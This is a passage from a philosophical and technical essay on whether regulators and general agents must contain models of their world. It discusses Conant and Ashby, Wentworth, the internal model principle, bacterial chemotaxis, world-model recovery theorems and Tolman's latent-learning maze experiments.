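- *Dynamical systems theory* describes states towards which a system tends to move. If the plan is such a state of the person and their surroundings together, it will not last as the surroundings change. If it is a state of the person alone, the same choice between dispositions and representations returns.

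Schlosser presents this as an inference to the only plausible explanation, not a proof. The argument depends heavily on rejecting dispositions as an alternative, and that rejection seems too quick. A vague plan might consist of dispositions to make further decisions, such as looking at beaches when a travel page appears or refusing a meeting in April. The critic would have to explain why these dispositions fit together and change together when you switch from Greece to Portugal. A single state that stands for the holiday explains that easily.

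The argument is a serious problem for those who, like Kiverstein and Rietveld, want to do without internal representations altogether. It is less of a problem for Hutto and Myin, who, as Steiner reports, already allow content in linguistic judgement and intelligent planning. Schlosser tries to extend the argument to more moderate critics by pointing out that people mostly use simple skills, such as typing, to carry out their plans. It would be hard to see how a plan could guide typing if typing involved no representations. But a person can carry out a plan to warm the house by switching on a thermostat, and the plan does not turn the thermostat's metal strip into a representation.

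### Content as a way of describing a mechanism

Deflationists reject an assumption shared by radical enactivists and most of their opponents, that if internal states have content, it is a real property of those states. Frances Egan separates a description of the mathematical function a mechanism computes from what she calls a gloss, which connects that function to the animal's surroundings. In the ant, the mechanism adds up distances and directions. In the gloss, we describe the total as standing for the way to the nest, which helps us see why the addition gets the ant home. If another animal used the same circuit to return to water, the circuit would compute the same sum, and only the gloss would change.

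We can usually predict a chess computer's next move far more easily by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a sensible move than by studying the physics of its circuits or the design of its program. Daniel Dennett calls this approach the *intentional stance*. On his deflationary view, a system has beliefs if the stance successfully predicts its behaviour. One theorem about controllers, in which an observer interprets a successful controller as having beliefs, gives a related idea mathematical form.

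Block's look-up machine behaves exactly like the planner it copies, so Dennett's intentional stance predicts both equally well and gives no reason to credit only one of them with beliefs. Egan would still see a factual difference between them, because the planner works out its answers and the machine retrieves them.

Steiner describes a related position that he calls methodological representationalism. Its supporters think that good models of cognition must use the concept of representation, but take no view on whether representations exist. Some regard representations as useful fictions.

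### What would count as evidence?

Steiner points out that finding a single mental representation would refute the claim that there are none, but only if people first agreed on what a mental representation is. No amount of observation could confirm the claim. Both sides have nevertheless said something about what would change their minds. On The Brains Blog, Hutto accepts that radical enactivism is false if content helps to explain even what Brooks's robots do. Hutto also accepts that a successful natural theory of content would refute it. Piccinini describes representationalism as a bet about how science will develop, and cites animals that store food in thousands of places and later retrieve it. A good explanation of that ability without representations would count heavily against representationalism and be the kind of result that Clark and Toribio asked for.

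Deflationary views are harder to test. Egan's view would be undermined if psychologists needed content to distinguish two mechanisms that computed the same function in the same way. Dennett's stance can fail for a particular animal if treating it as rational predicts its behaviour badly, but a discovery about the animal's wiring would not by itself show that it had no beliefs.

Suppose a neuroscientist changed the stored direction in an ant's brain and the ant ran in the new direction. This would refute the view that the ant was steering only by what it could sense, but Clark and Toribio, Egan, and Hutto and Myin could all accept the result.

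## Must a good controller contain a model of what it controls?

Changing the direction stored in an ant's brain would be difficult, and the result would apply only to ants. Some theorists have tried to prove a more general claim, that anything which controls its surroundings well enough must contain a model of them, or be one. If such a proof worked, an observer could infer the model from the behaviour without looking inside the animal.

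### What Conant and Ashby proved

The best-known attempt to show that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that the brain must model its environment to regulate it successfully and efficiently.

In their set-up, a system is in one of several states, S, each with a fixed probability. A regulator responds with an act, R, according to the probabilities p(R|S). The state and the act together determine an outcome, Z. Regulation is successful if H(Z), the entropy of the outcome, is as low as possible. The theorem is that the simplest regulator that achieves this minimum chooses its act by a fixed function of the state, R = h(S).

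Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, illustrates the proof with three equally likely states, three acts and these outcomes:

| | State s₁ | State s₂ | State s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act r₁ | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
| Act r₂ | z₃ | z₁ | z₂ |
| Act r₃ | z₂ | z₁ | z₁ |

Suppose the regulator performs r₂ in s₂ and r₃ in s₃, but tosses a coin between r₁ and r₂ in s₁. The outcome is z₁ five times in six and z₃ otherwise, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always performs r₁ in s₁, the outcome is always z₁ and the entropy falls to zero. Whenever a regulator mixes acts that lead to different outcomes in the same state, it can lower the entropy by favouring the outcome that is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes such acts. It may still toss a coin between r₂ and r₃ in s₂, since both lead to z₁, but Conant and Ashby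 call this unnecessarily complex, and without the coin the act is a function of the state.

This is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators, the unnecessarily complex ones, are not models. The function h may also be constant. If we add a fourth act that leads to z₁ in every state, a regulator that always performs it is optimal and as simple as possible, yet its acts carry no information about the system. Harwood doubts that it makes sense to call such a regulator a model.

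Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350°F would count as successful. The proof assumes the regulator can observe the system's state directly, so it never has to infer anything hidden. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls the premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. Harwood has since extended the result to noisy outcomes and imperfect knowledge in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

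Even when h is not constant, the theorem describes only which act goes with which state, so a look-up table satisfies it just as well as a planner does.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that regulators in the original theorem need only behave *as if* they had first worked out the system's state. The repaired theorem gives conditions under which a regulator must actually store what it has learned about that state.

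The regulator first receives some information, X, and keeps part of it, M. Later a second piece of information, Y, arrives, and the regulator has to act on M and Y alone. Y determines which decision, or "game", the regulator faces.

Imagine an animal that sees the morning sky and must decide in the evening whether to shelter. Three kinds of sky mean a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of rain. If sheltering is always worthwhile when the chance is above 40%, the animal can treat the second and third skies alike, and one bit of memory is enough. But if sheltering is worthwhile only above 60% on evenings when the animal has found food, it has to remember which of the three skies it saw, because it doesn't know in the morning whether it will find food.

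Wentworth's condition is that whenever two values of X support different probabilities for S, the best act differs for at least one value of Y. M must then distinguish those two values of X. If M must also be as small as possible, it cannot distinguish values of X that support the same probabilities. M therefore corresponds one-to-one with P(S|X), the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to the system's states after seeing X. M can store these probabilities in any code, so three arbitrary labels would do for the three skies.

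This is a much better argument for an internal model, because M is a stored state that carries information about the world and guides later acts. But it depends heavily on the requirement that memory be small. An animal that kept a complete picture of the morning sky would decide just as well, though the picture would be a record of what it saw rather than an estimate of the weather. Real animals also face a limited range of decisions and make them imperfectly. Later theorems about agents with many goals develop the idea that variety in an agent's tasks forces it to have a model.

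### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a similar claim, the *internal model principle*. Wonham (2018) gives an informal version in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*: if a controller tracks a signal well, part of it must model how the source of that signal changes over time. Bruce Francis and Wonham proved the best-known version for linear systems in the 1970s.

A cold store shows how it works. Let x be the number of degrees by which the store is too warm. The cooler changes the temperature at the rate u and the sun on the roof changes it at a constant rate d, both in degrees per hour. If x′ is the rate at which x changes, then

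x′ = u + d.

The obvious rule is to cool in proportion to the error, u = −kx. The temperature then settles where kx = d, leaving an error of d/k. With d = 6 and k = 3, the store stays two degrees too warm. A larger k shrinks the error but cannot remove it, because under this rule the cooler runs only while there is an error. Watt's governor loses a little speed under a heavy load for the same reason.

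Now add a term that accumulates past errors:

u = −kx − z, with z′ = cx.

The value of z stops changing only when x is zero, and x can stay at zero only if z equals d. This is integral control, which Watt's governor lacks. With c = 2, the store warms by at most 1.5 degrees, peaking about 40 minutes after the sun comes out, and then returns to the right temperature as z rises to 6.

Conant and Ashby regarded control by error as primitive because it can act only after an error has occurred. A cow in a cold wind does better, since its skin detects the cold and it generates extra heat before its blood cools. The cold store's controller could likewise measure the sunshine and cool accordingly. But if it relied on that measurement alone and underestimated the sun's effect by a tenth, the store would keep getting warmer. Integral control works without an accurate estimate of that effect.

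The "model" in the principle is the integrator, the part of the controller that produces z. The sun's effect is constant, so d′ = 0, and z obeys the same equation whenever the error is zero. A different kind of disturbance needs a different model. If the sun's effect grew by one degree per hour every hour, this controller would leave a permanent error of half a degree. For a disturbance that varies as a sine wave, the controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency.

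### Does z represent the disturbance?

Once the controller has settled, its sensor shows zero error in both bright sun and cloud, so the information about how hard to run the cooler has to come from z. This is more than reactive control. If a cloud suddenly blocks the sun, z is still 6, and the controller cools the store by up to 1.5 degrees too much before z falls. Like the displaced ant, it acts for a while on a stored value that is no longer right.

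However, z need not equal d. If the cooler is worn and delivers only half the cooling that the controller commands, the controller still removes the error, but z settles at 12. Warm air leaking through a door would also raise z, just as the sun does. So z tracks the command needed to cancel whatever is warming the store, which fits imperative content better than indicative content. "Cool this much" is correct with either cooler, but "the sun is adding 12 degrees an hour" would be false with the worn one, even though the control is perfect.

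*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) quotes a remark by Wonham that supports this reading. He called the environment in these theorems a "convenient fiction", a placeholder for the disturbances that the controller must cancel. The controller copies the pattern of the disturbance but need not contain anything about the sun or the door.

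The principle also needs strong assumptions. In Wonham's simplest version there are four:

- The whole system must end up moving in step with the source of the disturbance, wherever it starts.
- Regulation must be perfect.
- Outside signals may affect the controller only when there is an error.
- The controller's behaviour over time must reflect the state of the source.

A second version derives the third condition by requiring regulation to stay perfect when the properties of the system change.

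Perfect regulation implies an internal model only if some extra condition holds, as Sontag points out in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*. A system whose output is zero whatever happens to it regulates perfectly and contains no model. A perfectly insulated cold store would be an example. The principle also doesn't apply to an ordinary on/off thermostat, because it lets the temperature cycle around the target and so never regulates perfectly.

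### Integral control in a bacterium

*E. coli* has receptors that detect food and influence the motors it swims with. When the concentration of an attractant rises and then stays constant, the receptors' activity changes but soon returns to its earlier level. Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, explain that this adaptation relies on two enzymes, one that adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors and one that removes them.

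Experiments had shown that the activity returns precisely to its old level, even when the amounts of the proteins involved change greatly. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) proposed that integral control explains this. They showed that it is built into the structure of a leading model of the bacterium, by Barkai and Leibler, and argued that adaptation this robust requires it in some form. Sontag finds that the integrator in a version of the equations is the total concentration of bound and unbound receptors, which rises at a rate equal to the shortfall in activity, just as z rises at a rate proportional to x.

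In the cold store, if the sun's effect changes slowly, the remaining error is roughly proportional to how fast that effect is changing. An engineer would like to eliminate this error, but the bacterium uses the corresponding "error" to detect whether the concentration is rising or falling, which it needs to know to swim towards food. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes integral feedback as a robust way to measure such changes while smoothing out noise.

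The methyl groups therefore act as a record of the recent past, which the cell compares with the present. By Bechtel's standard, they represent the earlier concentration because they carry information about it that the cell uses. But the same doubt applies to them as to z, since the enzymes adjust methylation to whatever level restores the receptors' activity.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

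Braitenberg's carts and Beer's circle-catcher seem to succeed without a model, which counts against the claim that every good regulator has one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defend the claim in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* by changing what it means to have a model.

One definition of a good regulator treats the agent and its environment as two machines in a loop. The agent's internal state determines its act. The act and the environment's state determine the environment's next state and a sensor reading, and the reading updates the agent's state. An observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. A *regulating set* is a non-empty collection of these combinations, all within the good set, that the two machines never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

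Consider a thermostat with two internal states, "on" and "off". The room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches off if the new temperature is 21°C or more, switches on if it is 19°C or less, and otherwise stays as it was. If success means staying from 19°C to 21°C, the largest regulating set pairs "on" with 19°C and 20°C, and "off" with 20°C and 21°C.

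We can now interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 when the thermostat is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. Virgo and colleagues call such an assignment of beliefs a *consistent belief map* if the beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. The reasoner works out which states the agent's action could lead to from each state considered possible, then discards those that conflict with the sensor reading. The agent's next belief may be vaguer than the reasoner's conclusion, but it must not exclude any state the reasoner still considers possible.

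The thermostat passes the test. When it is on, the room must go from 19 or 20 degrees to 20 or 21. If the new reading is below the switching point, the only possible temperature is 20, and the thermostat stays on, a state that still allows 20. If the reading is high, the only possible temperature is 21, and the thermostat switches off, a state that allows 21.

The theorem's proof is short because the regulating set and the belief map contain the same information. The machines never leave the regulating set if and only if each environment state that the agent "believes" possible leads to one that it will "believe" possible at the next step. Because the regulating set lies within the good set, the agent always "believes" that its goal is met. So every good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently and that fit its goal. The proof doesn't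 need the special assumptions of the internal model principle, but it covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

Virgo and colleagues point out that the theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has a single internal state, so its "belief" is always that the world is somewhere in the regulating set. That set may be very complicated, but the doorstop's model is trivial because nothing in the doorstop varies with the world. A detective is at the other extreme, with an internal state that changes with every clue. Braitenberg's carts and Beer's agent lie in between. Unlike Conant and Ashby, Virgo and colleagues do not conclude that an engineer should start by building a model.

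They also connect their approach to Dennett's intentional stance, and hold that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. For example, an observer who is satisfied with any temperature from 18°C to 22°C can attribute vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat, 18 to 21°C when it is on and 19 to 22°C when it is off, without any change in the thermostat or the room. But the observer cannot attribute just any beliefs, because how the two machines behave determines which belief maps are consistent.

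A theorem that attributes a model to a doorstop cannot be used to distinguish agents that act on a model from those that merely react. A measure of how much the attributed beliefs depend on the agent's internal state might help, but Virgo and colleagues leave that for future work.

### Shared information between a regulator and its world

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) uses the lengths of computer programs instead of beliefs and copied dynamics. The *algorithmic complexity* of a record, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a thousand zeros has low complexity, while a record of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. A regulator is good if the record of what it controls has lower complexity with the regulator on than with it off. The difference is called the gap, Δ.

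Ruffini says a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program makes the shortest description of the world shorter. The number of bits saved is the information the two share. The main result assumes that shorter programs are more probable in advance. Under that assumption, the probability that the shared information falls short of Δ by k bits or more is at most a constant times 2⁻ᵏ.

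This conclusion is only probable, whereas the internal model principle specifies what the controller must contain. The conclusion also doesn't require the controller to copy any dynamics, so even the on/off thermostat can qualify. Nobody can compute K exactly, but ordinary data compression gives an upper bound.

The result is hard to apply to simple devices. A regulator cannot share more information with the world than its program contains. A thermostat with a 200-bit program can share only about 200 bits with the weather, even if it simplifies the temperature record by 10,000 bits over a long winter. Ruffini's bound makes that combination extremely improbable in advance, yet such a thermostat is easy to build. A large reduction in complexity therefore seems weak evidence of a detailed model when we already know that the regulator is simple and the weather is not.

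### Would an enactivist change sides?

Conant and Ashby's theorem should not change an enactivist's mind, because its "model" is just a rule that connects acts with states of the world, and the rule may be to do the same thing every time. Wentworth's theorem is more of a challenge because it implies that the controller stores an estimate of probabilities, which conflicts with the idea that agents can always rely on what their surroundings offer at the time. A critic could reply that real animals do not meet the theorem's conditions, or that an animal can keep the information outside its body, as the wall-following robot did.

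The internal model principle implies that part of the controller changes in the same way as the source of the disturbance. This is close to structural representation, especially when the part is an oscillator that keeps time with an external cycle. The controller also detects its own mistakes, since any error in x drives a correction in z. Hutto and Myin could accept this and still say that the oscillator matches the cycle without being true or false of it. The principle gives them no reason to say otherwise, because its proof depends only on how the two parts move. Ruffini's shared information gives them no reason either, because it is a kind of correlation between programs.

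Virgo and colleagues attribute beliefs that can be false, but an observer decides what counts as success. They suggest that enactivists might prefer a standard that comes from the organism, so that the good set is all the states in which the organism still exists. An autopoietic enactivist could accept such beliefs fairly easily, because they describe how a living thing keeps itself going in its surroundings and do not require a separate inner picture of those surroundings.

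## Does success at many different goals force an agent to have a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does well at enough different goals, an observer can work out from its choices alone how its surroundings respond to its actions. A controller that always does the same thing can satisfy the good regulator theorem, but it could not do well at all these goals. A robot that might receive any of a thousand instructions is in a similar position to Wentworth's animal, which had to remember the morning sky in detail because it did not know which decision it would face in the evening.

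### Goals and sub-goals

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P(s′|s,a). The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of these transition probabilities, each accurate to within a known error.

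The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot should choose the option that is more likely to succeed.

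The agent may do worse than the best possible agent, within a limit set by its *failure rate*, δ, which is a form of regret. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability V, this one must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)V, for every goal up to a given depth. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 90% as often as the best agent.

### How a choice reveals a probability

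Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. An observer sets it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can step left, push the door 25 times, and succeed if the door opens at most k times, or it can step right, push 25 times, and succeed if the door opens more than k times. The robot shuts the door again whenever it opens. Stepping right is the better bet when k is small, and stepping left is better when k is large. If the observer repeats the test with larger and larger values of k, a competent robot will at some point switch from right to left.

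A perfect robot switches at 18. It steps right when k is 17, because the chance of more than 17 openings is 51%, and left when k is 18, because the chance of more than 18 is 34%. The observer subtracts a half from the switching value and divides by 25, which gives 0.70. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 might switch at 17 instead, because stepping left is almost as good there, and the estimate would be 0.66. The observer needs to see only the robot's first step each time, not whether it pushes the door.

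The same method works for every transition. For a transition with probability p, goals of depth up to n and a failure rate of δ, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The door goal has a depth of 51, because each push adds two sub-goals and the first step adds one. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.097. This bound is looser than the 0.04 in the example because the formula must hold in every case.

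Greater depth can make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one has the same error bound of 0.097 if it does so on goals of depth 451. However, the bound can be too loose for rare events. If the door opened on only 1% of pushes, the bound at depth 51 would be about 0.021, which is larger than the probability of 0.01, so the agent might treat the door as never opening.

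Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals up to depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. With goals up to depth 200, it fell to 0.155 and 0.031. Goals deeper than that made almost no difference, presumably because the remaining error lay in what the agents had learned. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them.

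That is encouraging for using the method on imperfect agents. But the experimenters had programmed these agents to learn a world model and plan with it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model the agent already has, and does not show whether an agent trained without one would develop it.

### When no such model is necessary

Suppose instead that every goal concerns only the next step. If pushing opens the door 70% of the time and kicking opens it 40% of the time, the best agent pushes. It would also push if the chances were 7% and 4%, so an observer who sees it push learns that pushing is at least as good as kicking, but not how often the door will open. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent has only immediate goals, even optimal behaviour gives the observer no limit on any single transition probability. Their proof uses a world in which every action has the same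 effects. Any choice is optimal there, so any policy is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

Distant goals do not always require the probabilities either. A robot in Brooks's style could keep pushing until the door opened. Since the theorem sets no time limit, even a robot that wandered at random would eventually reach any state. The either-or goals are harder because the robot has to commit before it can see the outcome, and it cannot tell from its current surroundings how often the door will open. In Clark and Toribio's terms, that choice is representation-hungry.

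### New goals and new surroundings

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem about changes in the environment rather than the goal. An agent that copes with a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, which describes what affects what.

Richens and colleagues argue that coping with changes to the environment requires more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose each state of the world records whether it is raining and whether the ground is wet. To plan, a robot needs only the transition probabilities, which give the likelihood of each combination after each action. But it generally cannot work out from them whether rain wets the ground or wet ground brings rain, and it needs to know this to predict what happens if somebody puts a roof over the ground.

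In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) points out another limit. If a robot pushes a door and it stays shut, even exact transition probabilities do not generally determine whether the door would have opened if the robot had kicked it instead.

### Agents that act at random or cannot see everything

The 2025 proof covers only agents that never act at random, always see the full state and stay within a set failure rate on every goal. Later papers relax all three conditions.

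*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always do at least half as well as possible, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For the door at depth 51, with δ = 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.097 to about 0.18.

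Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original goal of at most 17 openings in 25 pushes is a long list of alternatives, one for each order in which the door could open or stay shut. Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives, such as having the door open three times in a row or having it stay shut once. An optimal robot prefers three openings in a row to the door staying shut once, since 0.7³ is 0.343 and the chance of the door staying shut is 0.3. It prefers the door staying shut once to four openings in a row, which have a chance of 0.24. From those two choices, we can infer that the probability of the door opening is between 0.68 and 0.72.

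The extension to agents that cannot see the whole state holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first step, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it will eventually reach the door and push it 25 times without knowing that it has. It needs to know the door's probability only to choose the first step. Cifuentes notes that the result depends on stating the goals in terms of hidden states. If the goals involve only what the agent can observe, an agent that always observes the same thing can be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world. A time limit might also undermine the result, since random wandering is slow.

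In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav avoid hidden states by recovering a model of what the agent will observe. They assume that the observer can restart the environment to question the agent repeatedly in the same situation, at least approximately.

Nayebi uses an agent's average regret over a set of test goals instead of its failure rate on every goal. This is more realistic, since most agents fail badly at something, but deeper goals can no longer make up for poor performance. If the average regret is 0.05, the result can't guarantee an average error of 0.05 or less in the world model, however deep the goals are.

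### What the agent has to remember

Nayebi also proves that low enough regret requires memory. Suppose Wentworth's animal has seen one of two morning skies, which mean an 80% and a 20% chance of rain, and the evening looks the same after either. If both skies leave it in the same internal state, it must bet the same way after both. It will then be right half the time on average, when it could have been right 80% of the time. That is a regret of 0.375, measured as a fraction of the best possible success rate. An animal with less regret must be in different internal states after the two skies at least some of the time.

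Such bets do not force the animal to remember *how* likely rain is, because it would bet on rain whether the sky meant an 80% chance or a 60% chance. To recover the actual chance, an observer has to offer the animal repeated choices between betting on rain and entering a lottery, changing the lottery's known chance of winning each time. Varying that chance serves the same purpose as varying k in the door example. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

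In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) tested a similar result in ForkWorld, a variant of the T-maze. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half the trials, the controls for "up" and "down" are swapped, and the agent can find out whether they are only by entering an arm and seeing which one it is in. Since the two kinds of trial require opposite actions at the fork, an agent that does well in both must arrive there with a different memory in each. The wall-following robot in the earlier T-maze didn't need different memories because it reached the junction in different positions, but the fork in ForkWorld is a single square, so an agent can't use its position there to tell the trials apart.

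A network without memory reached the correct end in 19% of trials. Always choosing the same action at the fork would have raised that to 50%, but the network often dithered there. Networks with memory reached the correct end in 75% to 88% of trials. Yamin and colleagues then trained a probe, a small model that predicts a fact from a network's internal activity, to detect whether the controls were swapped. When a network first arrived at the fork, the probe did no better than chance. Once a network with memory had tried an arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97% of the time.

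They also prove that an observer can decode the local transition probabilities from an agent's memory if that memory is good enough to predict the values of certain test goals. Those values are themselves predictions about the next step, which makes the result less surprising. In ForkWorld, using one network's internal activity to predict the next position at the fork reduced errors from 46% to 17%. Using the memoryless network's activity did not reduce them.

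### Patchy competence and wrong models

The observer who questions the robot about the door has to assume that the robot is good at such goals. If the robot were bad at them and stepped left whatever the value of k, the observer would conclude that the door almost never opens.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *World Models in Pieces*. If an agent falls clearly short on a set of goals, the same policy would count as good enough in some false model of the world. They also argue that real agents will always fall clearly short on some goals, and prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the present state will exceed any given failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

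Lu and colleagues therefore test each transition separately and accept an estimate only where the agent does well. In a maze of 625 squares, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent went almost directly to the key and the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. However, the test requires the true transition probabilities, or good estimates of them, in advance. In a simulator, it can show where an agent is reliable, but it is little help in learning about an unknown environment from the agent.

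The robot may also give a wrong answer because it planned badly, not because its model is wrong. Richens and colleagues suggest assuming that the agent acts almost as well as it could if its model were true. Their method then recovers that model, accurate or not. But this assumes that the agent has a model, which the theorem was supposed to establish.

### What success at a single goal reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find the either-or goals unnatural. They ask instead what an observer learns from a policy that is optimal for one ordinary task, which is to collect as much reward as possible over time. If the environment has n states and m actions, and every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, the policy carries exactly

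n log₂ m

bits of information about the environment.

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, knowing the optimal policy gives about 46 bits of information about the environment. A policy lists one of five actions for each of 20 states, so there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible policies. Each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which one is optimal narrows down the environments by a factor of 95 trillion. But describing the environment fully takes 1,900 independent probabilities, and 46 bits is far too little to specify them.

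An agent can follow this policy purely by reacting, since each action depends only on the state it currently sees. Even such an agent carries information about how its world works, in that an observer who knows the agent is optimal can learn something about that world from it. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form the information takes inside the agent.

### From recoverable to used

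The recovery theorems concern an agent's policy, not how the agent carries it out. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They also make no claim about what the agent knows. Yet they conclude that no path to general agents avoids learning a world model. This follows if learning a model means acquiring a policy from which somebody could derive one, but not if it means acquiring something the agent consults when it decides what to do.

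They also infer that the internal activity of any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model, because that activity determines the agent's policy. That seems too quick. The robot answers each question about the door with one first step, which shows only whether the switching point is above or below k. The observer gets the estimate of 0.70 by combining the answers to many such questions, and the proof gives no reason to think that anything inside the robot combines them.

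Still, the observer has less freedom here than when attributing beliefs to a doorstop, because the estimates have to match the real environment and a doorstop would fail that test. The memory theorems come closer to showing that the agent uses its internal state. If an agent at the fork goes up in one kind of trial and down in the other, and only its memory differs, that difference must affect what it does, whether or not the memory has content.

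### Could the agent be a table?

A look-up table copied from a planner, like the one modelled on Block's machine, poses a problem for any stronger reading of the theorem. If the table covers every goal up to some depth, it has the same policy as the planner. The theorem therefore applies to both, and an observer who queried the table about the door would get the same estimate of 0.70. If we say that the table contains the planner's model in a scattered form, we have to accept that an agent can contain a world model without predicting anything.

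By Cifuentes's formula, the 20-state environment has roughly 10³⁰⁷⁰ goals of depth 51 with two alternatives, and vastly more if the number of alternatives is unlimited. Training could cover only a tiny fraction of these goals, and no physical table could store an answer for each one. An agent that succeeds at goals drawn widely from this range must therefore be working out most of its answers rather than looking them up.

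However, the theorem's proof needs success at far fewer goals, as Nayebi notes. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Asking 25 questions about each would produce 50,000 answers, which a phone could easily store. A robot with that table and a list of routes between states could pass the observer's entire test. The evidence that an agent isn't using such a table therefore comes from its success at goals it has never encountered, and being able to recover the probabilities adds nothing to that evidence.

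Limited memory does favour something like a model. Instead of storing 25 answers about the door, the robot could save space by storing only the number at which its answer changes, which is 18. The fraction 18/25 is close to the probability that the door opens. If the robot also used this number to decide whether to bet on three openings in a row, or whether to go through the door or around it, the number would guide many different actions and so pass Sterelny's test for decoupling. But a trained network might instead store several rough approximations, each for a different family of goals, and the observer could recover much the same estimates from its choices.

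### Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like structure?

Wentworth has asked a more general question, known as the *agent-like structure problem*. If a system reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states, is it very likely to contain a world model and a search process that uses the model to find good actions? The recovery theorems address only the part about the world model, and only in terms of information.

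Some apparent counterexamples depend on somebody else's planning. A program that breaks into thousands of distant computers on a set date has a large effect on them but contains no model of them. Its author had the model, just as Block's programmers had the intelligence. We can exclude this case by requiring robust steering, because the program stops working once somebody repairs the flaw it exploits.

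An agent that mixes modelling and planning together is harder to rule out. It could start with a rough plan, pick at random one possible world that fits its experience, improve the plan slightly for that world, and then repeat with another. Eventually the plan would suit the agent's evidence as a whole, even though the agent had never stored an overall estimate of how the world works. This would usually take more computation than forming one estimate and planning with it. Efficiency may therefore favour agents with a separate model, but that would need its own proof.

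The difference in structure can matter when the world changes. Suppose someone oils the door and it now opens on 90% of pushes. A robot that plans from a stored probability has to revise only that number to update all its answers about the door, while a robot with a table has to replace the answers one by one.

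## Which behavioural experiments separate acting from a model from reacting?

A *revaluation test* puts an animal in the same position as the robot with the oiled door. Experimenters change something the animal has learned about, such as what a food is worth or where a path leads, without letting it practise the behaviour to be tested. Then they watch what it does first. If it adjusts at once and in the right direction, it must have combined the new information with stored information about what its actions lead to. If it carries on as before, past rewards may have strengthened the old action.

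The test grew out of an argument about why rats make fewer wrong turns in a maze with practice. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, stimulus-response theorists thought that practice strengthens connections between what a rat senses and what it does, much as a telephone switchboard connects incoming calls to outgoing lines. Edward Tolman thought that rats also learn how the maze is laid out.

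### Learning a maze without food

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze of T-shaped junctions, with doors and curtains that hid what lay ahead. Some rats always found food at the end, some never did, and some found it only from the eleventh day. UCF's *Psych in Real Life*, a teaching page, gives rough averages for the number of wrong turns:

| Rats | Day 1 | Day 11 | Day 12 |
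|---|---|---|---|
| Always fed | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Fed from day 11 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| Never fed | 30 | 16 | 16 |

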